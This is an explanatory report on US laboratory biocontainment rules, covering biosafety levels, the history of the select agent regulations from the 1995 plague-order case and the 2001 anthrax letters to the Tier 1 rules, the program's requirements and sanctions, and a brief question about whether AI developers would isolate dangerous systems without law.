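# Legal mandates behind biocontainment, from the US select agent rules to the Biological Weapons Convention, and what they imply for AI

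## What is biocontainment, and which kinds of rule govern it?

Biocontainment means the rooms, equipment and procedures that keep a pathogen inside a laboratory. Scientists need live pathogens to develop diagnostics, vaccines and treatments, and containment lets them do that work without infecting themselves or people outside. Kraus and Mirazimi's *Laboratory Biosafety in Containment Laboratories* traces the concept to the 1940s, when staff at the US Army Biological Warfare Laboratories in Fort Detrick, Maryland, developed the first sealed cabinet for handling dangerous microbes. According to LIMSWiki's *Biosafety level*, a soldier named Hubert Kaempf Jr. made the prototype in 1943 under the safety director, Arnold Wedum.

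In the United States, several kinds of rule apply to such laboratories. Federal law covers the most dangerous pathogens, research funders attach conditions to their grants, two health agencies publish an advisory manual, and an international treaty bans biological weapons. These rules differ considerably in whom they bind and what happens to those who ignore them, but they all concern a fairly concrete set of barriers and habits.

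### Barriers and procedures

A primary barrier is placed right at the hazard. The main one is the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure for handling open cultures, in which airflow carries droplets away from the worker's face. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*, based largely on federal guidance, also counts sealed centrifuge rotors and other closed containers as primary barriers. Gloves, gowns and respirators normally back these up. Where a cabinet is impractical, as in fieldwork or some animal studies, protective clothing may be the only barrier between the worker and the microbe.

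Secondary barriers are parts of the building, such as ventilation that keeps air inside the laboratory, anterooms and airlocks, zones that separate the laboratory from offices and public space, and systems that decontaminate liquid waste before it reaches the sewer.

Suppose a tube of tuberculosis bacteria cracks in a centrifuge. The sealed rotor traps the spray. The worker carries the rotor to a cabinet before opening it, so the cabinet draws in whatever escapes. If some bacteria still get into the room, a respirator protects the worker, and air flowing in from the corridor keeps the bacteria from drifting out when the door opens. Afterwards the worker sterilises the debris with pressurised steam in an autoclave. Each step depends on somebody following a procedure, since a sealed rotor does little to protect a worker who opens it on the bench. This is presumably why UNC ranks strict adherence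 to standard technique as the most important element of containment.

Laboratories combine these measures in four biosafety levels (BSL), each adding to the one below. The examples in the table come from a training lesson by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and most of the design features come from *Biosafety Levels*, a guide by ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office.

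| Level | Example organism | What the laboratory has |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Open benches, easily cleaned surfaces, standard good technique |
| BSL-2 | *Staphylococcus aureus* | Self-closing, lockable doors, sinks and eyewash, access to an autoclave or incinerator |
| BSL-3 | *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | All experiments in cabinets, air flowing inward from the corridor, respirators where the work calls for them |
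| BSL-4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | An isolated zone or separate building, with either gas-tight cabinets or full-body air-supplied suits |

BSL-4 laboratories come in two designs, which enclose either the pathogen or the worker. In a cabinet laboratory, all work takes place inside a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box whose exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency filters. In a suit laboratory, the worker wears a sealed suit supplied with air at positive pressure, so that if the suit tears, air flows out and keeps the room's air from entering. The worker leaves through a shower and a decontamination sequence.

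A biosafety level describes a way of working, and the organism alone does not determine it. Biologists also sort microbes into risk groups by how badly they harm healthy adults and how easily they spread, but UNC points out that an organism in Risk Group 3 does not automatically need a BSL-3 room. The laboratory director chooses the level after weighing the organism, the procedure and the likely routes of infection. Much of containment therefore depends on the local judgement of someone who also wants the experiment to go ahead.

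### Biosafety and biosecurity

Biosafety means protecting workers and the public from accidental exposure to pathogens. LIMSWiki cites a Health Canada count of more than 5,000 accidental laboratory infections worldwide up to 1999, with 190 deaths. Biosecurity means protecting pathogens from theft, loss and deliberate misuse. The two are easy to conflate because some measures, such as locked doors, serve both purposes.

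The anthrax letters of 2001 illustrate the difference between them. That autumn someone mailed spores of *Bacillus anthracis* to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people and sickening 17. The Justice Department closed its investigation in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* identifies him as a microbiologist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick. He was among the people with access to a flask of spores that the institute had kept since 1997, which investigators came to regard as the source. When the institute received the powder from the letter to Senator Tom Daschle for analysis, Ivins himself wrote a report on it, and PBS quotes his judgment that these were not "garage" spores.

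No court tested this account because Ivins took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors could file charges, according to The Black Vault's *Amerithrax Investigation*. A committee of the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, reviewed the laboratory evidence and emphasized how hard it is to quantify the link between the spores in the letters and the flask.

If the Justice Department was right, though, the cabinets and filters at USAMRIID could all have worked perfectly. They are designed to keep microbes from drifting out, and they can't stop someone who is allowed in the room from carrying a sample away. Labs guard against that with background checks, inventories, limits on who may enter, and colleagues who notice odd behaviour. In the more ordinary reverse case, a worker with a spotless record pricks a finger with a contaminated needle, and biosafety fails while biosecurity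 stays intact.

Some incidents involve both. In April 2025 officials halted all research at another Fort Detrick facility, the Integrated Research Facility of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. A letter to the US health secretary, published by Capitol Releases, cites reports that a quarrel between researchers led to deliberate damage to protective equipment. It also recounts the secretary's testimony that a contractor may have been exposed to Ebola. The reported damage was deliberate, but the possible harm was the kind of infection that biosafety is meant to prevent.

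US regulators separate the two ideas in their reporting categories. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must report any theft, loss or release to their regulator, the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run jointly. Theft means unauthorised taking and loss means a failure to account for material, and both are matters of biosecurity. Release means an occupational exposure or an escape from the primary barriers, so the programme's release statistics can include incidents in which nothing left the building.

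### Four kinds of rule

Two questions sort the rules on containment: whom does the rule bind, and what happens on a breach?

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it | Loss of registration, civil penalties, criminal investigation | The select agent regulations |
| Funding condition | Institutions that accept the money | The funder withholds or withdraws it | The NIH Guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids, for institutions with NIH grants for such work |
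| Advisory guidance | Nobody, unless another rule adopts it | No official penalty | The CDC/NIH biosafety manual |
| Treaty | States that have joined it | Complaints and pressure from other states | The Biological Weapons Convention |

Binding law carries the heaviest penalties but applies to a narrow range of work. The select agent regulations cover a government list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, and that list does not match the biosafety levels. It includes Ebola virus but not the tuberculosis bacterium, which the CDC gives as an example of a BSL-3 organism, so a laboratory can do high-containment work on tuberculosis without registering with the Federal Select Agent Program. The list also includes ricin, a plant toxin that cannot multiply or spread from person to person, because someone could use it as a poison. Other laws fill some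 of the gaps. For instance, federal workplace rules on bloodborne pathogens cover laboratories that handle human blood, whether or not they work with select agents.

A funding condition can cover much more of daily research, but an institution can avoid it by declining the money. The Biological Weapons Convention binds governments, so it affects laboratories mainly through the national laws those governments pass.

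Oddly, most of the actual guidance on containment is in the advisory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1984 and which sets out the four biosafety levels. In its foreword, the *BMBL 6th Edition* calls itself an advisory document that recommends best practices and says it is not intended as a regulatory document, "although we recognize that some may use it in that way."

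The National Academies' *Workshop Discussion* records that, at a workshop before the revision, an official involved in it asked whether the manual should become more prescriptive and "more regulatory in nature". The revisers instead moved away from regulatory language. In a set of slides on the new text, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, Potts reminded laboratories that "there are no BMBL police" and reported that the editors had removed "should" and "must" from the criteria for each level. For example, the old text said that the supervisor must enforce the access policy, while the new text says that the supervisor enforces it.

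Such advice takes effect through voluntary practice, meaning containment that people maintain without a legal or funding requirement, whether to protect themselves or because of professional norms or institutional policy. The manual's upkeep is an example. More than 200 scientists and other professionals contributed to the sixth edition. Potts said that revisions happen when needed, without continuous review, and that it is unclear whether there will be a seventh edition because each version takes so much time and money.

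### How law and advice mix

In practice the four kinds of rule refer to one another, as the select agent regulations show. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Biosafety* section (42 CFR 73.12, text current to 13 August 2026) requires anyone who must register under the regulations to "develop and implement a written biosafety plan" that matches the risk of the agent and its intended use. The plan must cover each agent's hazards, the safeguards for staff, public and environment, how to destroy contaminated material, and how to handle listed agents in rooms where unlisted ones are also present. The laboratory must review the plan every year and test it with a drill or exercise at least as often.

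The regulation requires that containment procedures "must be sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin", but it does not specify a biosafety level, airflow rate or type of cabinet for any organism. For those details, a laboratory drawing up its plan "should consider" the BMBL and the NIH Guidelines, wording that was already in the 2005 text of the Code of Federal Regulations. The regulators' planning template, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance*, also lists the BMBL as a resource and includes a disclaimer that it does not change the legal requirements.

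The law requires a registered laboratory to contain its agents and document how, but it leaves the technical details to the BMBL, a manual that is not binding. A laboratory does not break the law just by departing from the BMBL. It must still show that its procedures are sufficient, though, and inspectors have no better-known standard to judge them by. The manual therefore probably carries more weight in a registered laboratory than the phrase "should consider" suggests. The NIH Guidelines also vary in force. They bind a laboratory whose NIH grant requires them, but a laboratory with a select agent and no NIH funding is only told that it should consider them.

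Other authorities have made the same advice compulsory. A US military regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *32 C.F.R. Subpart C*, listed an earlier edition of the BMBL among its primary guidelines and provided that where such guidelines exist, "these will be followed". Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, states in its safety rules that the CDC, NIH and Department of Energy require the manual's risk assessment process. For researchers there, the process may be mandatory in practice even though the CDC calls the manual advisory.

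### What would remain without the statutes?

This layering makes it hard to tell what the law contributes. A worker in a BSL-3 room may wear a respirator because a regulation, a grant condition or an employer's policy requires it, or because they don't want to catch tuberculosis. The question for the following sections is therefore which parts of containment would remain without the statutes.

A first guess is that biosecurity measures depend on law more than biosafety measures do. Cabinets and suits protect the people who use them, so workers have their own reason to adopt them. Kaempf built his cabinet some sixty years before the Federal Select Agent Program began work in 2003, though this is weaker evidence for voluntary practice than it seems, because his wartime army laboratory ran on orders. Workers also have less selfish reason to be careful when a pathogen threatens someone else.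 Foot-and-mouth disease and bacterial wilt are both on the federal list, and a careless worker has little to fear personally from a cattle virus or a plant disease. Background checks and registration do not protect the worker at all, and they take time and money, so they seem most likely to depend on law.

People who study AI ask the same question because developers have mainly decided for themselves whether to isolate dangerous AI systems from the internet and the public. If laboratories stay contained largely through habit and self-protection, AI developers might manage something similar without a statute. But if laboratories do so mostly because the law requires it, experience with biocontainment gives little reason to expect AI developers to keep isolating their systems voluntarily.

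## How did pathogen control become federal law in the United States?

Federal rules on shipping dangerous human pathogens between laboratories had been in force for more than four years when the anthrax letters were mailed in 2001, and rules on animal and plant pathogens were older still. The law on possession changed after the letters. Until October 2001, anyone in the United States could lawfully keep plague bacteria or Ebola virus at home unless prosecutors could prove an intent to use them as a weapon.

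Congress added pathogen controls in stages, usually after a scare. Each stage shows what had been legal until then, and whether lawmakers were closing a known gap or reacting to the news.

### The mail-order plague case

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris of Lancaster, Ohio, who had some training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of freeze-dried plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier in Maryland. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) recounts the case from the perspective of the CDC, where Morse helped design the first controls. The supplier told Harris that only an established laboratory could open an account, so he faxed false details on a doctored letterhead, giving his home address as the laboratory's. The company approved the account and shipped the vials four days after he ordered them. Meanwhile, Harris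 had grown impatient and called to complain, and his description of the experiments he planned made the staff suspicious. They called the CDC, health officials called the police, and the police found the vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car.

Prosecutors then had trouble finding a crime. Burnham (1999), the FBI's head of domestic terrorism, told Congress in *Threat of Bioterrorism in America* that Harris "had broken no law in possessing the agent". Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud for lying on the order and received 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*. By then, tests had shown that the bacteria had lost much of their potency. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, a short official history, states that he obtained the bacterium illegally, but only the fraud was illegal.

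Informal vigilance worked here, up to a point. The Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria* credits a suspicious telephone operator at the supplier with raising the alarm. But the company had already accepted Harris's forged papers, and the operator raised the alarm only because he called, so a more patient buyer would probably have kept the vials.

The National Security Council then started a review of the federal rules. Officials found that the government restricted dangerous plant and animal pathogens to qualified people and institutions but had no comparable restrictions on human pathogens such as plague.

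### A rule for shipments only

A committee co-chaired by Morse and drawn from about a dozen agencies drafted a framework that the CDC presented to the Senate on 6 March 1996. Seven weeks later it became section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act. The programme's own web pages differ on why. The National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* (2010) traces the Act to the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, while the National Select Agent Registry's *About Us* (2013) begins with "mail-order plague". Both are probably right, since the bombing gave Congress a reason to pass a large terrorism bill, which also covered deportation and plastic explosives, and the Harris case prompted its few pages on pathogens.

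In the findings that open section 511 of *104th Congress Public Law 132*, Congress declared that both the transfer and the possession of hazardous agents should be regulated, but the clauses that follow require the health secretary to regulate only transfers. Lawmakers had heard about both problems. *Terrorist Access to Biologic Agents*, a news item from the time, quotes a CDC director's testimony that existing rules were "not completely effective at controlling possession and transfer" of human pathogens.

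The CDC's regulation, 42 CFR 72.6, took effect on 15 April 1997. The Federal Register's *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996) sets out how a shipment was to work:

1. The CDC kept a list of select agents. Morse counts 42 entries on the first list, and *Trimming tiers*, a later review, counts 46.
2. A facility that wanted to send or receive one registered with the CDC and certified that it met the appropriate biosafety level.
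3. For each shipment, the two facilities filled in a form naming the agent, the amount, its intended use and both registration numbers.
4. An official at the receiving facility, normally someone other than the researcher, vouched for the person making the request. An official at the sending facility checked that the receiver's registration was valid.
5. The receiver confirmed arrival, and a copy of the form went to a central file open to law enforcement.

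Lying on the form could bring up to five years in prison, and other knowing violations up to one year. The rule closely fitted Harris's case, since he would have had no valid registration number to give.

The rule also gave the CDC/NIH biosafety manual more legal force than it has now. Some commenters objected that the manual consisted of vague guidelines, but the CDC incorporated it into the regulation because no other biosafety standard had national and international recognition. A registered facility therefore had to meet the manual's requirements for its biosafety level.

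The CDC told commenters that the rule did not cover possession. A laboratory that held listed agents but neither sent nor received them never had to register. When asked how officials would know that a facility had destroyed its stock, the CDC answered that it relied on management oversight and employees' sense of responsibility, backed by stiff penalties. The agency had designed the rule partly to avoid building a large new regulatory structure, and it trusted voluntary practice for agents that were not transferred.

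### What Congress knew in 1999

Two years later a House subcommittee examined the results. In the House Committee on Commerce's *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (1999), the subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, noted that only about 120 facilities had registered, although officials had forecast 200 to 300. He suspected widespread evasion, since investigators could hardly prove an illegal transfer unless they caught someone in the act. Some laboratories might also have had no duty to register because they exchanged no listed agents. With no rule on possession, the CDC could not easily tell which explanation was right. The agency had inspected roughly a dozen registered facilities and had ordered one to stop all work on a dangerous agent.

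Burnham cited two cases involving ricin. In 1995 Canadian customs officers found a container of ricin powder in Thomas Lavy's car, along with guns, white supremacist literature and $98,000 in cash. They confiscated the ricin and let him go, and his possession of it broke no US federal law. In 1997 police arrested Thomas Leahy for shooting his stepson and found a makeshift laboratory in his basement, where he had apparently produced ricin. The Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 covered possession only for use as a weapon, and prosecutors doubted they could prove that Leahy intended this. He pleaded guilty only after they charged him over a different poison, nicotine sulfate, which he had mixed with a solvent and put in a spray bottle.

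These cases are fairly good evidence of a gap, while Burnham's statistics are weaker evidence. The FBI opened 37 cases involving weapons of mass destruction in 1996 and 181 in 1998, but more than three-quarters of those from 1998 and 1999 were threats to release something biological, usually anthrax. Most of the people making such threats had no anthrax, so a possession law would do little about them. Harris added to the alarm in February 1998, when the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas with what agents thought was deadly anthrax. The Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) reports that it was a harmless vaccine.

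Some members of Congress doubted that new controls on dangerous biological agents would help. Bart Stupak argued that naturally occurring infections killed over 100,000 Americans a year and that heavy security might drive laboratories to abandon research that protects against those infections. Henry Waxman worried that policing laboratories would damage the CDC's working relationship with them. Two of the sceptics' points look prescient. Stupak observed that the people who had committed crimes with these agents were laboratory staff trying to infect personal enemies, rather than terrorists. Gene Green pointed out that many people who handle the agents have no criminal record until they misuse them, so background checks would not keep them out.

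A week earlier, the Clinton administration had proposed making unauthorised possession a crime and screening laboratory workers. Upton warned against waiting for an attack, and described the history of policy in the area as one of "reaction to bad events". Possession was still unregulated when the anthrax letters arrived in autumn 2001.

### The laws that followed the anthrax letters

While looking for the sender of the letters, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory holding *Bacillus anthracis*, particularly the Ames strain found in the victims. The CDC could name only laboratories that had sent or received the bacterium since April 1997, and Morse thinks the list was probably incomplete. Congress had discussed this gap two years earlier, and it now hindered a murder investigation.

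President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, when the investigation was only weeks old. Section 817 added two offences. The first, punishable by up to ten years in prison, is possessing any biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the person planned to use the agent as a weapon, which had been their difficulty with Leahy.

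The second offence, 18 USC 175b, bars a "restricted person" from possessing, shipping or receiving a select agent. The category covers people under indictment for or convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people a court has committed to a mental institution, and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also covers people in the country illegally and most nationals of states the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. This offence looks more like a response to the events of the time, since none of the cases Burnham described had depended on a suspect's record or nationality, and nobody yet knew who had sent the letters.

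Neither offence required anyone to tell the government where the pathogens were. On 23 October 2001, three days before Bush signed the Act, the House had passed a separate bill, *HR 3160*, that would have extended the 1996 registration system to punish unregistered possession. Before such a requirement became law, the American Society for Microbiology, the main professional body, supported registration for every laboratory that kept live cultures of select agents, according to MLO's *Congress considers greater federal oversight of labs handling select agents*.

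Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 12 June 2002. The Act (42 USC 262a) extended federal control beyond the transfer of select agents to their possession and use. It required anyone holding a select agent to register, let the health secretary inspect facilities, and had the Attorney General check whether each person who needed access fell into a restricted-person category or had suspected links to terrorism. A parallel part (7 USC 8401) gave the Department of Agriculture its own list of agents that threaten animals, plants or their products. The economic damage from a potential outbreak weighed heavily in the choice of those agents.

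In the Act, Congress also required an interim rule and set its effective date (Federal Register, 2002). The CDC published that rule on 13 December 2002, and it replaced the 1997 regulation on 7 February 2003. By November 2003 the two agencies had to amend their rules so that they could issue provisional registrations and grant provisional access (Federal Register, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2005), presumably because the paperwork and checks were running late. Final rules followed in March 2005.

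Germany had anthrax hoaxes in 2001 but no attack, and it passed no new biosecurity law in response. Morse, drawing on work by Jonathan Tucker, attributes this partly to Germans regarding bioterrorism as a branch of infectious disease control. Germany also had less need for a new law, because scientists there had needed a state licence to work with dangerous pathogens since the Reich Epidemic Act of 1900. The anthrax letters explain why the United States legislated in 2002, but much of the new law was a basic licensing system that Germany had built a century earlier to protect public health.

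### The insider problem and Tier 1

Neither Act would probably have stopped Bruce Ivins, the man the Justice Department eventually blamed. He worked with anthrax as part of his army job, so he had a peaceful purpose for possessing the spores, and his institute was the kind of laboratory that registration is meant to approve. Green had raised essentially this problem.

The attribution is less certain than the policy built on it might suggest. The National Academies' 2011 review left the scientific link to the flask uncertain, and even a definite match would not have shown which of the people with access had taken the spores. The case for insider controls is still fairly strong, because it depends only on the weaker claim that somebody with legitimate access was responsible. Morse writes that the spores' presumed origin in a federal laboratory was important in shaping the later rules.

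The military was the first to act on the investigation's findings. The Department of Defense issued a security directive, and the army built a "biosurety" programme for its laboratories, which covered safety, security and staff reliability together. Some other laboratories also set up personnel reliability programmes before federal regulations required them. Employers therefore introduced some of the measures against insider threats, which weakens the guess that biosecurity depends on statute throughout, although the army's programme was based on orders.

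Meanwhile, researchers were complaining about the opposite problem. The 2005 rules applied the same controls to every agent on the list, regardless of how dangerous it was, and the list kept growing. *Trimming tiers* reports 79 agents on the list by 2008. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel, recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk.

Executive Order 13546, which President Obama signed on 2 July 2010, addressed both concerns. The order, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, directed the health and agriculture departments to designate as Tier 1 the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating damage to the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. It also directed them to consider shortening the list, and required agencies to review any of their security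 rules that went beyond the new standards and to revise or rescind them where appropriate. One reason it gave was that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research.

The order allowed 15 months for a proposed rule and 27 for a final one. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), the departments published the proposal on 3 October 2011 and the final rule on 5 October 2012, each within three days of its deadline. A federal panel had picked 13 agents for Tier 1, including anthrax, plague, Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease, and the full list fell to 66.

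For Tier 1 agents, the rule added physical barriers and alarms. It also required laboratories to assess people's suitability before granting them access, keep assessing it afterwards, and brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Colleagues and supervisors may notice changes in a person that a check of past records would miss. The government introduced these staff requirements eleven years after the letters, so panic is a poor explanation for them. Because of the delay, the first laws after the attack focused on outsiders and people with bad records, although Congress had heard about the insider risk in 1999.

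### The amendments of 2022

Congress revised the statute again in section 2311 of Public Law 117-328. According to the notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, the Act had previously required the health secretary to set safeguards in proportion to an agent's risk, "including the risk of use in domestic or international terrorism". The revision added the risks of release, theft and loss. Congress also rewrote the provisions on training and on reports to Congress, and authorised funding for 2023 to 2027. The previous authorisation had covered 2002 to 2007, so the programme had run for about fifteen years without a current one.

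Before these changes, laboratories already had to report releases, thefts and losses, and the regulations required a biosafety plan, so the changes closed no gap comparable to the one over possession. The amendment mostly changed the wording of a counterterrorism statute to match a programme that had regulated laboratory accidents since 2003.

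## What must a laboratory do under the Select Agent Program, and what happens if it does not?

If a university microbiologist wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium that Larry Wayne Harris ordered by post in 1995, her university must follow the select agent regulations, which for human pathogens are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The university must get approval for the people, the rooms and the work before any bacteria arrive, and keep accounting for all of them afterwards.

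### Does the strain count?

Plague is on the select agent list, but the regulations don't cover all plague bacteria. They don't apply to an agent in its natural environment, such as plague bacteria in a colony of infected prairie dogs. Nor do they apply to dead bacteria, as long as the laboratory killed them by a method it has validated and then checked that nothing would grow. The programme also excludes certain weakened strains by name, including plague strains missing particular stretches of DNA they need to cause full-blown disease.

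Anyone can ask for a further exclusion. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 mentions one new request, for a modified African swine fever virus. The Department of Agriculture's half of the programme denied it.

If an excluded strain would answer her question, the microbiologist can use one and avoid nearly all the requirements that follow. The exclusion gives researchers a fairly strong reason to choose the less dangerous organism where they can, at very little cost to the government. But if she wants to test a vaccine against the fully virulent bacterium, the university has to register.

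Because plague is on the health department's list, the university would register with the CDC. A laboratory that held only foot-and-mouth virus would register with the Department of Agriculture. One that held anthrax, which threatens both people and livestock, could choose either agency as its lead.

### Getting the certificate

The university applies using APHIS/CDC Form 1, which the CDC shares with APHIS, the Agriculture Department's inspection service. The university describes the facility, lists the agents it wants and the people who will have access to them, and states what work they will do and in which rooms. The certificate covers only what the form describes, so the university has to file an amendment if the microbiologist later wants another freezer room or a different experiment. The programme approved 960 amendments in 2024, roughly four for every registered entity, and 551 of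 them changed the description of work it had already approved.

The university must also appoint a responsible official, who answers to the programme for everything the university does with plague. This person must have the authority to act on the university's behalf, have a physical presence at the site, and make sure someone inspects every registered room at least once a year. The 1997 rule already required an official to vouch for each shipment, but the present official is responsible for the whole operation. That responsibility gives the official a reason to stop a colleague's experiment, even if the colleague sees none.

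Everyone who will have access to the agent then applies for a security risk assessment, in which the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a restricted person under the 2001 law. A person has access if they could get hold of the agent, even if their job does not involve handling it. Unapproved cleaners and repair crews can enter only under escort or when they cannot reach the agent.

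Approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people held it at the end of 2024. During that year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people whom the FBI had identified as restricted. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, and six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison. Four people appealed, and none succeeded.

A refusal rate below half a percent suggests that the checks are a coarse filter, but it doesn't mean they are useless, since people who expect to fail have little reason to apply.

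Besides the biosafety plan, the university writes a security plan and an incident response plan, and it reviews and drills all three every year. The security plan covers matters such as locks, inventories, computer systems, lost keys and unauthorised visitors. The incident response plan covers theft, spills, storms, power cuts, bomb threats and workplace violence. In 2024 the programme contacted 26 registered entities in the path of hurricanes and other severe weather, and none needed help.

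After the university submits the form, inspectors visit to check that the laboratory matches it. The programme issues the certificate only after the university has met every requirement, which can take years. In 2024 the programme had 15 applications under review, 12 of them left over from earlier years. It approved seven, including one dating from 2019. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, for instance if they were still building their laboratories, but a university that applied now probably could not start work by next term.

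### The extra rules for plague

Plague also comes under the stricter rules for Tier 1 agents. In 2024, slightly more than half of the registered entities (119 of 230) were approved for at least one Tier 1 agent.

The regulations are unusually specific about security for Tier 1 agents. The university must place at least three barriers between an intruder and the bacteria, such as a locked building, a locked corridor and a locked laboratory. An intrusion alarm must cover the registered rooms whenever they are empty. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they arrive. The university must also run an occupational health programme for everyone with access.

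The rules on staff are looser. To guard against insider threats, the university must carry out the suitability assessments that the 2012 rule introduced, and give staff a way to report concerns about colleagues and themselves. The regulation leaves most of the content of these procedures to the university, including which questions to ask and how much weight to give a divorce, a debt or a run of angry emails.

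### Working with the bacterium

To get plague bacteria for the microbiologist from another laboratory, the university files APHIS/CDC Form 2, and the programme must approve the transfer before the bacteria are shipped. The approval lasts 30 days. The university must confirm receipt within two business days of the parcel's arrival. If the parcel is more than 48 hours late, the university must report the delay.

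The programme approved 231 transfers across all agents in 2024, and senders and recipients cancelled 47 approved shipments before they were sent. Only two of that year's approvals in the CDC's part of the programme involved plague.

The sender of a select agent does not have to be registered. Of the 231 approved transfers, 53 were imports and 22 came from unregistered laboratories that had found a select agent in a diagnostic specimen. A hospital that identifies plague in a patient's blood must notify the programme and then either register, send the sample to a registered laboratory, or destroy it. Laboratories reported 12 identifications of plague to the CDC in 2024, nine in animals and three in people.

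Once the bacteria are in the freezer, the university must keep an inventory of its long-term stocks that lists their strain, source, quantity and location, and records who took material out, when, and why. It also keeps a separate log of who entered the laboratory and when. It must retain these records for three years so that inspectors can compare them with the freezer's contents. These checks work better for toxins than for bacteria, because a thief could take a trace of a living culture and grow more elsewhere without changing the number of vials.

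Some experiments need separate permission. The regulations restrict three kinds:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, where it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control
- making DNA that carries the genes for the most lethal listed toxins, of which only botulinum neurotoxin currently qualifies
- combining the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 in ways that transfer genes for virulence

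If the microbiologist wanted to make plague resistant to an antibiotic that doctors use against it, the experiment would probably fall in the first group. The programme received only two requests for restricted experiments in 2024, both for botulinum neurotoxin, and approved both. The category is narrow, and an experiment that might help plague spread more easily between people falls in none of the three groups, although the university would still have to describe the work in its registration.

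If bacteria go missing or someone is exposed to them, the university must tell the programme immediately and follow up with APHIS/CDC Form 3. It must report a lost vial even if the vial turns up the next day. The duty also applies to laboratories outside the programme, such as the hospital with the blood sample.

Every three years the university applies to renew its registration, and the programme normally inspects the whole facility again. To leave the programme, the university must prove that it has destroyed its stock or transferred it to another registered entity. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew, and the number registered fell from 291 to 230.

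### How often inspectors come

The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced. Most (141) were verification visits, in which inspectors look at the parts of a registration where they think problems are most likely. The programme covered 230 entities, so it averaged somewhat less than one inspection per entity.

In July 2026, the newest annual report on the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* list was the 2024 edition. For 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program has published narrower figures on how quickly it reports its inspection findings. It issued 164 final inspection reports that year, 88% of them within its target of 30 business days. The government funding lapse in October and November caused all but one of the delays.

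The 164 reports include seven on visits made in 2024 and leave out 12 on visits made in December 2025, which were still pending at the end of the year. If no other reports were outstanding, inspectors made about 169 visits in 2025, roughly 14% fewer than the year before. The 43-day lapse took up 12% of the year, so it could explain most of the drop.

### From corrective plan to prison

Sanctions range from a supervised corrective plan to a prison sentence. The programme itself can suspend or revoke a registration, but it refers cases to other officials for fines, and only prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

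| Sanction | When it applies | Maximum | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Serious or repeated failings without imminent danger | No penalty; the entity agrees a timetable for repairs | One new plan |
| Suspension | A violation endangers health, public safety or agriculture | Loss of all or part of the registration until the entity fixes the problem | None |
| Revocation | The entity repeatedly fails to comply, or can't or won't comply | Loss of the registration | None |
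| Civil fine | Violation of the regulations | $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution in the statutes, before inflation adjustments | One referral |
| Prison | Unregistered possession, or transfer to someone unregistered | Five years | 14 matters notified to the FBI |
| Prison | Possession by a restricted person | Ten years | Included in the 14 |

If inspectors find that the university's inventory is badly out of date, they will probably invite it to join the corrective action programme, which is voluntary, and then monitor its progress. If the university declines, it has 30 days to fix the problem on its own before it risks suspension or revocation. A corrective action plan can last for years. Of the two entities with plans in 2024, one had started its plan in 2020.

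To seek a fine, the CDC refers the university to the health department's inspector general. The table shows the maximum fines Congress set in 2002. By 2024, inflation adjustments had raised the health department's maximums above $400,000 for an individual and $800,000 for an institution. The only referral in 2024 went to the Agriculture Department's investigators and concerned inventories and records. Since 2015, there have been between zero and seven referrals a year.

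The 14 notifications to the FBI are a poor measure of criminal conduct, because entities have to report the events behind them whether or not anyone suspects a crime. Nine concerned losses. The entity recovered the material in one case, and the programme attributed the other eight to record-keeping, such as a failure to note that someone had used or destroyed a vial. Two more notifications involved agents found outside registered space or missing from the inventory. The other three involved a trespasser who never reached a registered room, a former employee connected with a loss, and a suspected phishing email.

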